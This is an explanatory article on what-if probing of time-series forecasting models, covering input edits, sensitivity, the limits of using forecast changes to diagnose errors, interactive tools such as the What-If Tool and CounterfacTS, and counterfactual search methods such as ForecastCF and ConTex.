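# What-If Probing of Forecasting Models: Changing Inputs, Comparing Forecasts, and the Limits for Diagnosing Errors

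## What a what-if probe is and what it measures

A what-if probe is a test in which someone changes part of a predictive model's input, runs the model again and compares the new prediction with the old one. For example, an engineer at a power company might raise tomorrow's temperature by three degrees in a demand model's input and see how much the forecast changes. The test requires only the ability to run the model twice, so it works on both a one-line equation and a large neural network.

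Planners use such probes to compare possible futures, which Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call scenario-based forecasting in the *Forecasting with regression* section of their forecasting textbook. Developers also use them to look for faults, reasoning that something is wrong with the model if a forecast moves the wrong way or barely moves when it should. This diagnostic use is harder to justify, and an example small enough to work by hand shows most of its problems.

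What-if probing goes by many names. Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PRAXA*, analyzed the what-if features described in 134 papers on visual analytics and human-computer interaction. They found much the same structure under the labels sensitivity analysis, scenario modeling, perturbation-based analysis and counterfactual analysis. Only 2% of the workflows used time series. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, cover machine-learning models in general, but they begin with a question that applies unchanged to forecasting: "How would changes to a data point affect my model's prediction?"

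### The model and the edit

A time series is a run of measurements in time order, such as a town's hourly electricity use. A forecasting model takes in a recent stretch of the series, the *history window*, and returns values for a number of future steps, the *horizon*. Many models also take in *covariates*, other series that help forecast the target series, such as temperature for electricity use or price for sales. Some covariates, such as public holidays, are known in advance, but the user has to supply assumed future values for others, such as temperature.

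*Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function from L past values to H future values, with covariates that cover both periods. In one set-up, L is 168 and H is 24, so the model uses a week of hourly values to forecast each hour of the next day. We can write the forecast as f(x), where x is the history and covariates together.

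A very small forecaster will serve as the example. It uses only the last value of the series and one covariate, and it forecasts one step ahead:

next value = 10 + 0.8 × last value + 2 × covariate

With a last value of 100 and a covariate of 5, the forecast is 10 + 80 + 10 = 100. This is the *baseline forecast*, the forecast for the unedited input. Now raise the covariate from 5 to 8 and leave the last value alone. That change is the *edit*, and x′ denotes the edited input. The new forecast is 10 + 80 + 16 = 106. The *forecast change* is the forecast for the edited input minus the baseline forecast:

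f(x′) − f(x) = 106 − 100 = +6

Spreadsheet analysts do the same subtraction. Grossman (2008), in *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics*, calls the result the change-from-base and recommends reporting it, because a manager learns more from seeing that profit rises by $1 million from a base of $9 million than from seeing only the $10 million total. Jang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What If TSF*, apply it to forecasting models that accept a written scenario, subtracting the model's forecast without a scenario from its forecast with one. They caution that the forecast without a scenario is only what the model produces when nobody specifies one, not a forecast of a world in which nothing happens. Similarly, the +6 in the small example is relative to a baseline covariate of 5, which somebody measured or assumed.

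*Sensitivity* is the forecast change per unit of a small edit. The example has a sensitivity of 2 to the covariate and 0.8 to the last value, and because the equation is linear, these figures hold for edits of any size. Most models are nonlinear, so their sensitivity can differ from one input to the next. For a differentiable model, sensitivity is the gradient, the slope of f at the given input. Berthelier and colleagues built one of their test series from the formula 5 + 10X + 20Y². A forecaster that had learned this formula exactly would have a sensitivity of 40 to Y at Y = 1, but moving Y from 1 to 2 would raise its forecast by 60.

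Over a longer horizon, the forecast change is a list of numbers, one per step. Extending the example means feeding each forecast back in as the last value. With the covariate at 5 throughout, the baseline stays at 100. If the covariate rises to 8 for the first step only, the forecasts are 106, 104.8 and 103.84, so the change fades from +6 to +4.8 to +3.84. If the covariate stays at 8, with the same coefficient of 2, the changes are +6, +10.8 and +14.64, and they eventually level off at +30.

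Hyndman's *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010) warns that once past values of the target appear in the equation, the covariate's coefficient has a clear meaning only for given past values. A Utrecht University explainer, *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs*, gives the carry-over to the next step as the product of the two coefficients. Here that is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per unit, or 4.8 for an edit of 3. A probe result therefore means little without a record of which steps were edited. Averaging the forecast changes over the horizon can also mislead, since a change of +6 followed by one of −6 averages to zero. Jang and colleagues compute a signed average to judge direction and an average of absolute changes to judge whether the forecast moved at all.

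In a real forecaster, numbers such as 0.8 and 2 are set during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model until its forecasts fit past data. The model's *training distribution* is the range and combinations of inputs it learned from. An *off-distribution input* is very improbable under that distribution, even if each of its values is ordinary. Suppose that in the training data a covariate of 8 always came with last values near 130, while last values near 100 came with covariates near 5. Then 100 and 8 are both ordinary values, but they never appeared together in the training data. The equation still returns 106, without any warning that the combination is unusual.

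### Three questions about one number

People bring three questions to a result like +6, and it is easy to run them together:

- How does the model respond to the edit?
- How would the world respond to the same change?
- Is the model wrong?

The +6 fully describes how the forecast from model f changes between the two inputs, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result. Forecasters built on language models need a little more care because they may produce different forecasts from identical inputs. Jang and colleagues ran each configuration three times and reported the spread. Even with repeated runs, the result applies only to one pair of inputs, and a nonlinear model may respond quite differently from another starting point.

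A what-if probe measures how a model's forecast changes when an input changes, which may differ from what would happen if someone changed that input in the world. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the textbook section *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, use the example of a beach resort where ice-cream sales and drownings rise and fall together because temperature and visitor numbers affect both. In the Boston University course notes *Causal Inference I*, a regression of drownings on ice-cream sales has a slope of 0.032, so adding 100 to the ice-cream figure raises the forecast by 3.2 drownings. That increase describes the regression correctly, but it gives a city no reason to ban ice cream because it doesn't show what a ban would do. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos add that such a correlation is still useful for forecasting, so the model need not be a bad forecaster.

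Ordinary model-building does little to prevent this. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) contrasts explanatory modeling, where researchers carefully construct the function f from a causal theory, with predictive modeling, where they often construct it from the data. Most forecasting models are predictive.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not establish how the phenomenon being modeled works. Accuracy is whether the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is whether the explanation matches the model. Neither check takes the workings of the phenomenon as an input. A what-if probe consists of the model's own outputs, which makes it about as faithful to the model as an explanation can be, so the argument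 applies fully to it. Oh and Jin concede that accuracy can be reason enough to trust a prediction. They also allow a response seen in a model to serve as a hypothesis, provided that theory, experiment or other outside evidence supports it.

Whether the model is wrong depends on what actually happened, which the +6 does not include. The *forecast error* is the forecast minus the outcome, f(x) − y. If the baseline forecast was 100 and the outcome was 96, the error is +4. Textbooks differ on the sign. The chapter *Error measures* in a text on demand forecasting puts the forecast first, as here, while Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, subtract the forecast from the observation. They also point out that "error" in this sense means the unpredictable part of an observation, not a mistake. A single error of +4 may be bad luck, but an average error that stays well away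 from zero over many forecasts is a bias, which counts against the model.

This question doesn't arise for the spreadsheet analyst in Grossman's primer, which advises making sure the model is free of conceptual errors before the analysis begins. Someone who probes a forecasting model to find its faults cannot assume it has none.

### The error in a forecast change

A little algebra shows how far a forecast change can speak to the model's errors. Write y for the outcome that followed the original input, and y′ for the outcome that would have followed the edited one. The correct forecast change is then y′ − y, the *reference response*. Subtract it from the forecast change and regroup the four terms:

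[f(x′) − f(x)] − [y′ − y] = [f(x′) − y′] − [f(x) − y]

The left side is the error in the forecast change. The right side is the forecast error at the edited input minus the forecast error at the original input. Both sides contain the same terms in a different order, so the identity holds for every model and every edit.

The small forecaster always gives 100 and 106. The table keeps those forecasts and varies the world around them.

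| Outcome at covariate 5 | Outcome at covariate 8 | Error of baseline forecast | Error of edited forecast | Reference response | Error in forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 106 | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| 96 | 102 | +4 | +4 | +6 | 0 |
| 100 | 103 | 0 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 95 | 111 | +5 | −5 | +16 | −10 |

If the forecasts are 100 and 106 and the outcomes are 96 and 102, both forecasts are 4 too high, but the forecast change is exactly right. Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels any constant bias. Jang and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes models with different baseline levels easier to compare, but it also means that someone looking for faults can't detect a constant bias from the forecast change.

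The probe returns +6 whatever the outcomes are. If they are 100 and 103, the baseline forecast of 100 is perfect, but the forecast change is twice as large as it should be. Checking the baseline against its outcome would not reveal this error. If the outcomes are 95 and 111, the baseline forecast is 5 too high and the forecast with the changed input is 5 too low, so the forecast change is 10 too small.

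The identity also implies that a model with no error at either input has no error in the change. But an ordinary accuracy test covers inputs that occurred, and the edited input usually did not. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *WhatIf-Bench* that real data contains one realization of the covariates and the target, and that experiments that change the covariates to see what follows are usually infeasible. So y becomes available once the horizon has passed, but y′ usually never does.

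A model can make good baseline forecasts and still use covariates poorly. Berthelier and colleagues built a target series from three real ones, as the square root of road traffic plus electricity use minus the square of solar output. They gave two pre-trained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, all three series as covariates, including their values over the forecast horizon, so the covariates fully determined the target. With eight weeks of hourly history and a two-week horizon, Chronos-2 forecast better from the target's history alone, with a normalized squared error of 0.188 against 0.238 for TabPFN-TS. When the covariates were added, the error of TabPFN-TS fell to 0.0008, while that of Chronos-2 rose slightly to 0.194.

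Chronos-2 makes some use of covariates. Its error on electricity data fell from 0.204 to 0.009 when the covariate was a copy of the target. Berthelier and colleagues compared accuracy and did not edit the covariates, so they did not measure how edits change the forecasts. Still, a model that gains nothing from covariates that determine the target is unlikely to respond correctly when someone edits them.

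Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, found a milder case on the Delaware River, where the water level at one gauge follows the level at another, about 100 miles upstream, by roughly 14 hours. When the models also received the upstream readings, Chronos-2's scaled error fell from 7.16 to 6.74. The error of a linear model with 840 parameters fell from 8.82 to 6.69, about the same as Chronos-2's. Ranking the two models on history alone would have shown little about which made better use of the upstream readings.

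Judging whether a forecast changed correctly therefore requires a reference response from outside the probe. In some benchmarks this comes from a simulator, and for weather and fluid models it comes from physical laws. Comparable real cases provide a rougher reference. Some researchers plant a fault and check whether probing reveals it, while case reports and user studies record what people find when they probe models in their own work.

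## Editing table rows, images and time series by hand

Several tools let users run what-if probes without writing code. Google's What-If Tool, released in 2018, works on table rows and images. Sequences are harder to edit because their values depend on one another, and several research groups have built separate tools for them.

### Table rows in the What-If Tool

Wexler and colleagues launched the What-If Tool in September 2018 as a feature of TensorBoard, a browser dashboard for machine-learning models. The user supplies a trained model and a set of data points. The tool runs the model on every point and draws each one as a dot, or as a thumbnail if the points are images. Clicking a dot opens an editor that lists the point's features and the model's score. The user types a new value and reruns the model, and the editor shows the new score with the size and direction of the change.

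The 2019 paper demonstrates this on census records, with a neural network and a linear classifier that both predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Wexler and colleagues loaded 500 people's records and picked a person on whom the two models disagreed. This person had a capital gain (profit from selling assets) of $3,411. The linear classifier predicted high income, but the network's score for high income was 0.336, below the threshold of 0.5. The researchers changed only the capital gain, to $20,000, and reran both models. The network's score rose to 0.991, which flipped its prediction to high income, and the linear classifier's prediction stayed the same.

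So far the network's response looks like common sense, since people with large capital gains tend to be well off. It looks less so with another function of the What-If Tool, a button that finds the nearest counterfactual example. A counterfactual example is an input close to the original for which the model gives a different, chosen prediction. Some methods construct one from scratch, but the What-If Tool searches only the data points that the user loaded and returns the most similar one that the model puts in a different class. The result is therefore always a recorded case.

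"Most similar" needs a definition, and the What-If Tool adds up a distance for each feature:

- For a numeric feature, the distance is the absolute difference between the two values, divided by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset.
- For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the two values match. If they differ, it is the probability that two data points from the dataset share the same value.

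Suppose two people differ by 7 years in age, with a standard deviation of 14, and by 6 working hours a week, with a standard deviation of 12. Each difference is half a standard deviation, so each adds 0.5 to the total. Suppose they also differ on a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for half the dataset. Two people picked at random match on that feature half the time, so it adds another 0.5. The default is the L1 norm, which sums the three values to get 1.5. Users can switch to the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, which is about 0.87.

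Under the rule for categories, a mismatch usually counts for less in a feature with many values. If 90% of people share one value and 10% have another, two random people match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a mismatch counts as a distance of 0.82. If a feature has ten equally common values, a mismatch counts as only 0.1. The nearest counterfactual can therefore often differ in a feature with many values, such as occupation. In the launch post's census example, the nearest counterfactual had a different occupation and a slightly different age.

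For the person with the $3,411 capital gain, raising the gain to $20,000 changed the network's prediction to "high income". But the nearest counterfactual, the most similar person the network already classified as high income, had no capital gain, was slightly younger and worked more hours a week.

Both results describe the network correctly. The edit changed only one feature, while the counterfactual differs in three, so the counterfactual doesn't show which of them mattered. A user can investigate by setting only the capital gain to 0 and rerunning the model. The distance formula also affects the result, because a few very large gains raise the standard deviation of that feature, and the drop from $3,411 to 0 then adds less to the distance.

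The rest of the explanation comes from the What-If Tool's partial dependence plots, which show how the model's score changes as one feature varies. For a numeric feature, the tool takes 10 evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest in the data, substitutes each into the chosen data point and reruns the model. For a categorical feature, it substitutes the most common values. The plots showed that the linear classifier's score moved in only one direction as capital gain increased. The network had learned that a small gain indicates a low income and a large gain a high one, but that a gain of 0 doesn't necessarily indicate either. About 90% of the people in the data had a gain of 0.

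A dip like this is easy to miss. If gains run from 0 to $100,000, ten evenly spaced values lie about $11,111 apart, and none falls near $3,411. To see the dip, the user has to enter a narrower range, which the What-If Tool allows. The tool can also average the curves over all data points, but an average can hide differences between people. If the score rises by 0.2 for half of them and falls by 0.2 for the rest, the averaged curve is flat.

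None of these functions shows whether the dip is a fault, because that depends on what people with small capital gains actually earned, and the editor only reruns the model. The loaded data may contain the answer, since census records include actual incomes and the What-If Tool can sort and color the points by them. A flat curve is sometimes more informative, and one led a researcher to a software bug.

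The same functions work on models that predict a number, but these models have no classes, so a counterfactual must be defined differently. The What-If Tool's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as the most similar point whose prediction differs by at least a set threshold, which is one standard deviation of the model's predictions by default.

### Images, and the end of support

For images, the editor can only replace one picture with another. The launch post includes a demonstration with 250 photographs of faces and a model that detects smiles. If a user swaps a smiling face for an unsmiling one, the person, lighting and background may also change, so the new score doesn't show what the mouth contributed. To test the mouth alone, the user has to retouch the photograph in other software and load the result. The What-If Tool doesn't draw partial dependence plots for images. Its default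 distance also ignores features whose values are unique to each data point, such as encoded images, but users can supply their own distance function.

Google no longer supports the What-If Tool. Its last release, version 1.8.1, dates from October 12, 2021, according to RepositoryStats, and PyPI's *witwidget* page still lists it as the current version for notebooks. In November 2022, a user asked for a missing function in the support thread *Is there some demo about Uses Predict API that with multi params?* (Guo, 2022), and a Google developer replied that there were no plans to add features of that kind. TensorBoard's *Releases* page describes the plugin as unsupported in its entry for version 2.12.3 and directs users to Google's Learning Interpretability Tool. The code is still public, and Ecosyste.ms recorded its last change in September 2024.

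The page for the replacement, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, lists text, images and tables as supported data types, but not the time series needed for forecasting.

### What changes for a sequence

In 2021 a user wanted to load 30 years of monthly Canadian economic data into the What-If Tool, change some variables and see how the others responded. In the thread *Can the What If Tool be used for economic time-series data?* (Segal, 2021), a Google developer replied that the tool would work if the task were to predict one variable from the rest, but that it "isn't built for analyzing time-series prediction models".

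It is possible to force a series into a table by giving each row columns for yesterday's value, last week's value and so on. But an editor for table rows changes one cell and leaves the others alone, and forecasters often use inputs that someone computed from other inputs. Suppose a model uses the mean of the last seven days as well as the last value:

next value = 10 + 0.5 × last value + 0.3 × seven-day mean + 2 × covariate

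With seven past values of 100 and a covariate of 5, the forecast is 100. If the user raises the last value to 114, the seven-day mean rises to 102 and the forecast rises by 7.6, to 10 + 57 + 30.6 + 10 = 107.6. If the user forgets to update the mean, the forecast rises by only 7. The model has then received an input that could never occur, because six values of 100 and one of 114 can't have a mean of 100.

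The mistake grows with the horizon. When the model forecasts the second day, it uses its own first forecast as the newest value, so the seven-day mean must include that forecast too. The second day's change is +4.7 with the correct mean and +3.5 with the old one.

Feeding forecasts back in also carries an edit from one day to the next, as in the earlier small forecaster, 10 + 0.8 × last value + 2 × covariate. The table compares several edits to that forecaster. At baseline, the covariate is 5 and the forecast is 100 on both days.

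| Edit | Forecast change, day one | Forecast change, day two |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate 8 on day one only | +6 | +4.8 |
| Covariate 8 on day two only | 0 | +6 |
| Covariate 8 on both days | +6 | +10.8 |
| Last past value raised by 10 | +8 | +6.4 |
| Every past value raised by 10 | +8 | +6.4 |
| Steeper past trend, first value fixed, last value up by 10 | +8 | +6.4 |
| Steeper past trend, last value fixed | 0 | 0 |

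The effects of the two single-day covariate edits add up to the effect of the two-day edit because the forecaster is linear. In a nonlinear model they may not, so a two-day scenario needs its own run. A model that returns its whole horizon in one pass doesn't feed its forecasts back in, so an edit to day one's covariate affects day two only if the model learned in training to connect them.

Edits to past values show why users should record exactly what they changed. Someone might raise one point, a segment or the whole level of a series, steepen its trend or enlarge its seasonal swings. Because this forecaster uses only the last value, raising that value has the same effect as raising the entire history by the same amount. Steepening the trend changes the forecast if the first value stays fixed, but not if the last value does. A report that "the model ignores trend" could therefore be true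 for only one version of the edit.

Editing a past value also differs from editing a future covariate, because a past value is a measurement and changing it describes a history that didn't happen. A future covariate is usually an assumption, and its edited value may still come true. If tomorrow is three degrees warmer than assumed, the power company can check the edited forecast against the outcome.

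### Editing visits and covariates

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) lets users edit medical histories. Its model, a recurrent neural network, reads a patient's past visits one at a time and estimates the risk of a later diagnosis, such as heart failure. The model receives each visit as a list of 1,400 zeros and ones, with one digit for each possible diagnosis, treatment or prescription. When a user adds a prescription to a visit, RetainVis changes a 0 to a 1, leaves the other visits unchanged and reruns the model on the whole sequence.

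Users can also change the time between visits. The model receives each interval in three forms: the number of days, 1 divided by that number, and 1/log(e + days), which shrinks more slowly as the interval grows. If a user shortens an interval from 30 days to 10, the second figure rises from 0.033 to 0.1 and the third from 0.29 to 0.39. RetainVis recalculates all three, so they always describe the same interval.

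The model works with gaps between visits, so shortening one gap by 20 days moves every later visit 20 days earlier. To move only one visit earlier, the user must shorten the gap before it and lengthen the gap after it by the same amount.

RetainVis has another control that resembles a what-if probe but changes the model instead of the patient's record. The model gives each medical code an attribution score, which is the code's share of the predicted risk. A doctor who disagrees with a score can ask for a higher or lower one, and the software then adjusts the model's parameters.

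The obvious way to edit a numeric series is to drag a point on a chart. *Interactive Probing of Multivariate Time Series Prediction Models* (Xu, Li and Wang, 2021) describes a tool that does this for freight traders, who forecast shipping rates from series such as cargo loadings and commodity prices. When the user drags a point up or down, the software converts the movement in pixels into a value, and a server reruns the forecasting models, which include linear regression and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The tool shows how each model's new forecast differs from its original one and keeps every scenario the user has tried in a history table.

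The chart must show a value for the coming period before the user drags anything. Xu and colleagues use forward fill, which copies the last known value ahead. By default it fills only one period, to limit the build-up of errors. They leave to future work better filled-in values based on the statistical patterns of each series.

In one worked example, a trader worries that heavy rain will cut Brazil's iron ore exports. The trader lowers Brazilian loadings by 2,000 tons, and the forecasts for the Brazil–China route drop by about 2 on average. The trader also considered changing the iron ore price, but the example edits only the loadings. A flood that stopped production would probably change both, whereas the drop of about 2 is the models' response to lower loadings at an unchanged ore price.

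Commercial forecasting products let users make similar edits to many series at once. In Amazon Forecast, which AWS has closed to new customers, the user uploads replacement values for a covariate or writes a rule. The example rule in AWS's *What-if analysis* documentation multiplies the price by 0.85 at every store outside Tacoma. The product then plots the new forecasts against the baseline. DataRobot's *No-Code AI Apps* describes changing covariates that are known in advance to see how the forecast for retail stores responds. Dataiku's *What if? analysis for time series* notes that a change carries over into later periods, and Dataiku's software can save several scenarios and show them side by side. Users can also set the analysis to a past date, which lets them compare the baseline forecast with the actual outcome before they edit the inputs from that time. If the date is from the model's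 training data, this comparison will probably make the model look better than it is. The forecast for the edited inputs can't be checked in the same way, because the outcome under those inputs is unknown.

### Editing the shape of a series

Dragging points one by one is a slow way to change the shape of a whole series. CounterfacTS, the tool that Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS*, present, has sliders for this. The software first splits the series into parts:

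series = trend + season + residual

trend = intercept + slope × time + bend

The season is the repeating pattern, the residual is what remains after removing trend and season, and the bend is the trend's deviation from a straight line. One slider multiplies the slope, another shrinks the bend to make the trend straighter, and a third multiplies the season. The software then adds the parts back together. Setting the seasonal slider to 2 turns daily swings of 10 units into swings of 20 around the same trend. Other controls shift the whole series, add noise, or limit an edit to a segment the user selects.

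Four features summarize the result: the strength of the trend, its slope, its straightness and the strength of the season. Seasonal strength, for example, is

1 − variance(residual) / variance(residual + season)

which is close to 1 for a clean daily cycle and close to 0 for noise. One slider can shift several features, so CounterfacTS recalculates all four after each edit. It also applies every new combination of edits to the original series, which keeps successive edits from piling up.

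CounterfacTS also plots the series as dots on a two-dimensional map, where series with similar features lie close together. The map shows whether an edit has moved a series away from the training data. Kjærnli and colleagues demonstrate this with series 386 from a set of electricity records. The series covers a week of hourly values, and a neural network forecasts the last 24 hours. It sat in a crowded part of the map, and its scaled error was 0.683, against an average of 1.019 for the test data. A sparse region held 13 other test series with a median error of 6.485. Kjærnli and colleagues saw a sudden upward jump partway through the week in examples from that region, so they raised the level of the second half of series 386. Its dot moved into the sparse region, and its error rose to 7.951.

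The error of 7.951 is measured against edited values, because nobody had measured an outcome for the edited series. The raised half of the series includes the 24 hours that the network forecasts, so the edit raised the values for those hours too. The error is meaningful only if electricity use would have stayed high after such a jump.

The 13 real series offer some support for that assumption, since the network did badly on them too. Kjærnli and colleagues also multiplied the later part of every training series by a factor of 2 to 5 and retrained the network on the edited series. Its median error on the 13 real series fell from 6.485 to 2.244, so the edited series resembled the real ones enough to be useful. The mean error fell only from 34.2 to 31.4. A few real series had been almost flat before their jump, a shape the edits didn't imitate, and their errors remained very large.

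### Scaling one property and recording a ratio

*PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) automates this kind of editing. It changes one property of the history window by several amounts and measures the effect on one property of the forecast, such as its maximum, its trend or its value at a given step.

The simplest edit raises or lowers a single point. To avoid an isolated spike, PAX-TS moves the neighboring points as well:

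new value = old value × (1 + α × position weight × level weight)

Here α is the size of the edit, for example 0.1 for an increase of 10%. The position weight is 1 at the chosen point, shrinks with distance, and is 0 outside a set range. The level weight is the smaller of the neighbor's value and the chosen point's value, divided by the larger, so a neighbor at a very different level moves less. In a flat series of 100s, with the settings that Kreuzer and colleagues used, raising one point by 10% adds 10 to it, 7.8 to the points next to it and 3.7 to the points two steps away. The formula is for positive series, since a mix of positive and negative values would make the level weight negative.

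Other edits shift the whole window by a fraction of its mean, scale its variance, or tilt its trend. PAX-TS can tilt the trend while holding the first value, the last value or the middle of the window in place. Kreuzer and colleagues hold the first value because that worked best in early trials. Holding the first value moves the last value the most, which matters for any model that depends heavily on the last value.

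After rerunning the model, PAX-TS computes a change ratio:

change ratio = (property of edited forecast − property of baseline forecast) / distance between the two inputs

Kreuzer and colleagues repeat each edit at six sizes, from −10% to +10%. They flip the sign of the ratio for the downward edits, then average all six ratios. In the small forecaster, raising only the last value from 100 to 110 moves the forecast to 108, so the ratio is 8/10 = 0.8. Lowering it to 90 gives −0.8, which becomes 0.8 after the sign flip. The average is 0.8, which equals the forecaster's sensitivity to its last value.

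This match doesn't hold when the edit is smoothed. If the edit also raises the two preceding points by 7.8 and 3.7, the forecast still rises by 8, because the forecaster doesn't use those points. But the distance between the inputs is larger, so the ratio falls to 0.61 if the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, and to 0.37 if it is the sum of the absolute changes. Change ratios are therefore useful for comparing edits made the same way, but they don't give the forecast change per unit of a single input.

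Averaging can also hide a response. If a forecast rises by the same amount whether the input goes up or down, the sign flip makes the two ratios cancel, and the input appears to have no effect. The census network might behave this way around a small capital gain, with higher scores on both sides. Kreuzer and colleagues found in early experiments that upward and downward edits of equal size tended to give opposite ratios before the sign flip, so cancellation was not a common problem for edits of up to 10%, though it could become one with larger edits.

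Editing each step in a 20-step history window takes 121 runs of the model, six for each step plus the baseline. The results can be shown in a grid of how every past step affects every forecast step. With several series, the same procedure shows how editing one affects the forecasts of the others. On a set of seven electricity series, one model's forecasts for two of the series depended more on a third series than on those two series' own histories.

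Kreuzer and colleagues ran the method on seven forecasters and ten datasets. On monthly rainfall, the grid for the most accurate model had diagonal stripes, because each past month mainly affected forecasts for the same time of year. The grid for SegRNN, which was considerably less accurate, had a single vertical line, because its forecasts depended mostly on the most recent month and very little on earlier ones.

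Similar patterns appeared throughout the benchmark. Kreuzer and colleagues sorted 60 grids by appearance and scored the forecast errors relative to those of a naive forecast, with 1 meaning no improvement over it. The 24 grids with a line at the last step averaged 0.96, and the 12 with diagonals across the whole window averaged 0.42. The five grids with distinct regions of positive and negative response had the best average, 0.29.

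These averages mix easy and hard datasets, which limits what we can learn from a single grid. On three of the ten datasets, no model did considerably better than the naive forecast. If a series holds little usable information beyond its last value, a good model will depend on that value too, and its grid will have the same vertical line as SegRNN's. On the rainfall data, the line is evidence against SegRNN because another model used a yearly pattern in the same history to produce better forecasts.

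## Automatic search for the input change that produces a chosen forecast

Instead of editing the input by hand to see how the forecast changes, the user can choose a forecast and have software search for a small edit that produces it. A power company might ask what change to last week's demand would bring tomorrow's forecast peak below a substation's capacity. The edited history is a counterfactual example. Unlike the counterfactual examples that the What-If Tool finds, it can be a history that never occurred.

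### The search objective

The user sets a lower and an upper limit for each step of the horizon. The search then looks for the edited input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

total = range penalty + λ × size of the edit

Luo and Yin (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanation-Based Cryptocurrency Price Prediction*, define the range penalty as a sum over the horizon:

range penalty = sum of [max(0, lower limit − forecast) + max(0, forecast − upper limit)]

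A forecast step outside its range increases the loss by its distance to the nearest bound, and a step inside the range adds nothing. The user also chooses λ, which sets how heavily the size of the edit is penalized relative to missing the range.

Take the small forecaster again, 10 + 0.8 × last value + 2 × covariate, with a baseline forecast of 100 and a target range of 106 to 110. The range penalty starts at 6. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps:

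new input = old input − step size × gradient of the total

Suppose first that λ is 0. With a step size of 0.5, each step raises the last value by 0.4 and the covariate by 1, in proportion to the model's sensitivity to each, which raises the forecast by 2.32. After three steps the forecast reaches 106.96 and the search stops. Training uses the same kind of steps to adjust a model's parameters, which stay fixed in this search.

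The second term depends on how we measure the size of an edit. If we add up squared changes, the smallest edit that produces a forecast of 106 raises the last value by 1.03 and the covariate by 2.59. If we add up absolute changes, the smallest edit raises the covariate by 3 and leaves the last value alone. Squaring penalizes large changes more heavily, which spreads the edit across inputs, while using absolute changes concentrates it on the few inputs with the highest sensitivity. The result also depends on the units. If we recorded the covariate in tenths, its sensitivity would drop to 0.2 per unit, and the smallest edit under the absolute measure would change the last value instead.

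A large λ can stop the search short of the range. With squared changes and λ = 0.5, the total is smallest at a forecast of 104.64, because any further edit would raise the penalty for changing the inputs by more than it would lower the penalty for missing the range. In a neural network, the search can also stall, or reach the range through different edits depending on where it starts.

### ForecastCF

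In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023) brought this kind of search to forecasting with an algorithm called ForecastCF, which edits the history window of a single series. At each search step, it disregards forecast values already within their target ranges and edits the window to move the others toward the middle of their ranges.

ForecastCF's objective has no term for the size of the edit. The edits tend to stay small because the search starts from the original series, moves in small steps, and stops when the whole forecast is in range or after 100 steps.

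Wang and colleagues score the results with four measures:

- *Validity* is the share of forecast steps that fall in the target range.
- *Stepwise validity* measures how long the forecast stays in range without a break, counting from the first step.
- *Proximity* is the straight-line distance between the edited and original series, so lower is better.
- *Compactness* is the share of input steps that the edit leaves almost unchanged.

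They describe the last two as measures of "data manifold closeness", meaning closeness to the inputs that real data produce, but both compare the edited series only with the original. Plausibility is a separate property, which *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines as having values that fall within the range of the dataset and don't register as outliers. An edited series can pass or fail that test whether the edit is small or large.

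The experiments tested ForecastCF with four neural networks on each of six datasets, including cash withdrawals, tourism, share prices and patients' blood pressure. Its validity ranged from 0.557 to 1.000. In all 24 combinations, ForecastCF beat two simple alternatives, one that rescales the whole history window and one that retrieves a real series from the training data. Validity fell when Wang and colleagues asked for a bigger change or a narrower range.

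Luo and Yin added the missing edit-size term and tested the result on 18 cryptocurrencies, but their tables are inconsistent. For seven-day forecasts from one network, validity is 0.924 in one table and 1.000 in another, and the figures for individual currencies average about 0.39.

### ConTex

*ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes solving a new search problem for every series because this is slow and can produce inconsistent edits across series. It also criticizes ForecastCF's use of targets that depend on the series being edited. A target close to a series' own level is easier to reach, so reaching it doesn't show how hard it would be to reach a target fixed in advance.

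Their method, also called ConTex, trains a second neural network to produce the edits. This network receives the history window, the current forecast and a description of the target, and returns two numbers for each past step. The *mask*, between 0 and 1, determines whether to change the step, and the *strength* determines by how much and in which direction:

edited value = original value + mask × strength

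With a mask of 0.9 and a strength of +10, a value rises by 9. With a mask of 0, it stays the same.

The training objective has four terms: the forecast's distance from the middle of the target range, a smoothed count of the forecast steps outside that range, the average absolute change to the input, and a penalty on masks that spread over many steps or whose values aren't close to 0 or 1. Training takes between 5 and 70 minutes. After that, an edit takes about 0.007 seconds, compared with averages of 16 to 108 seconds for ForecastCF on the cash withdrawal data.

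Voets and colleagues tested four forecasting models on four datasets. They set flat and rising targets based on the spread of each model's forecasts. ConTex had higher validity than ForecastCF in all 16 combinations. The table gives the results for one combination, N-HiTS on cash withdrawals.

| Method | Validity | Compactness | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastCF | 0.519 | 0.366 | 4.1 |
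| ConTex | 0.971 | 0.447 | 16.0 |
| Shift the whole window | 0.648 | 0.031 | 13.0 |
| Retrieve a real window | 0.914 | 0.041 | 14.6 |

ForecastCF made the smallest edits here, and its edits were smaller than ConTex's in every combination. Voets and colleagues reasonably reply that a small edit is of little use if the resulting forecast misses the target.

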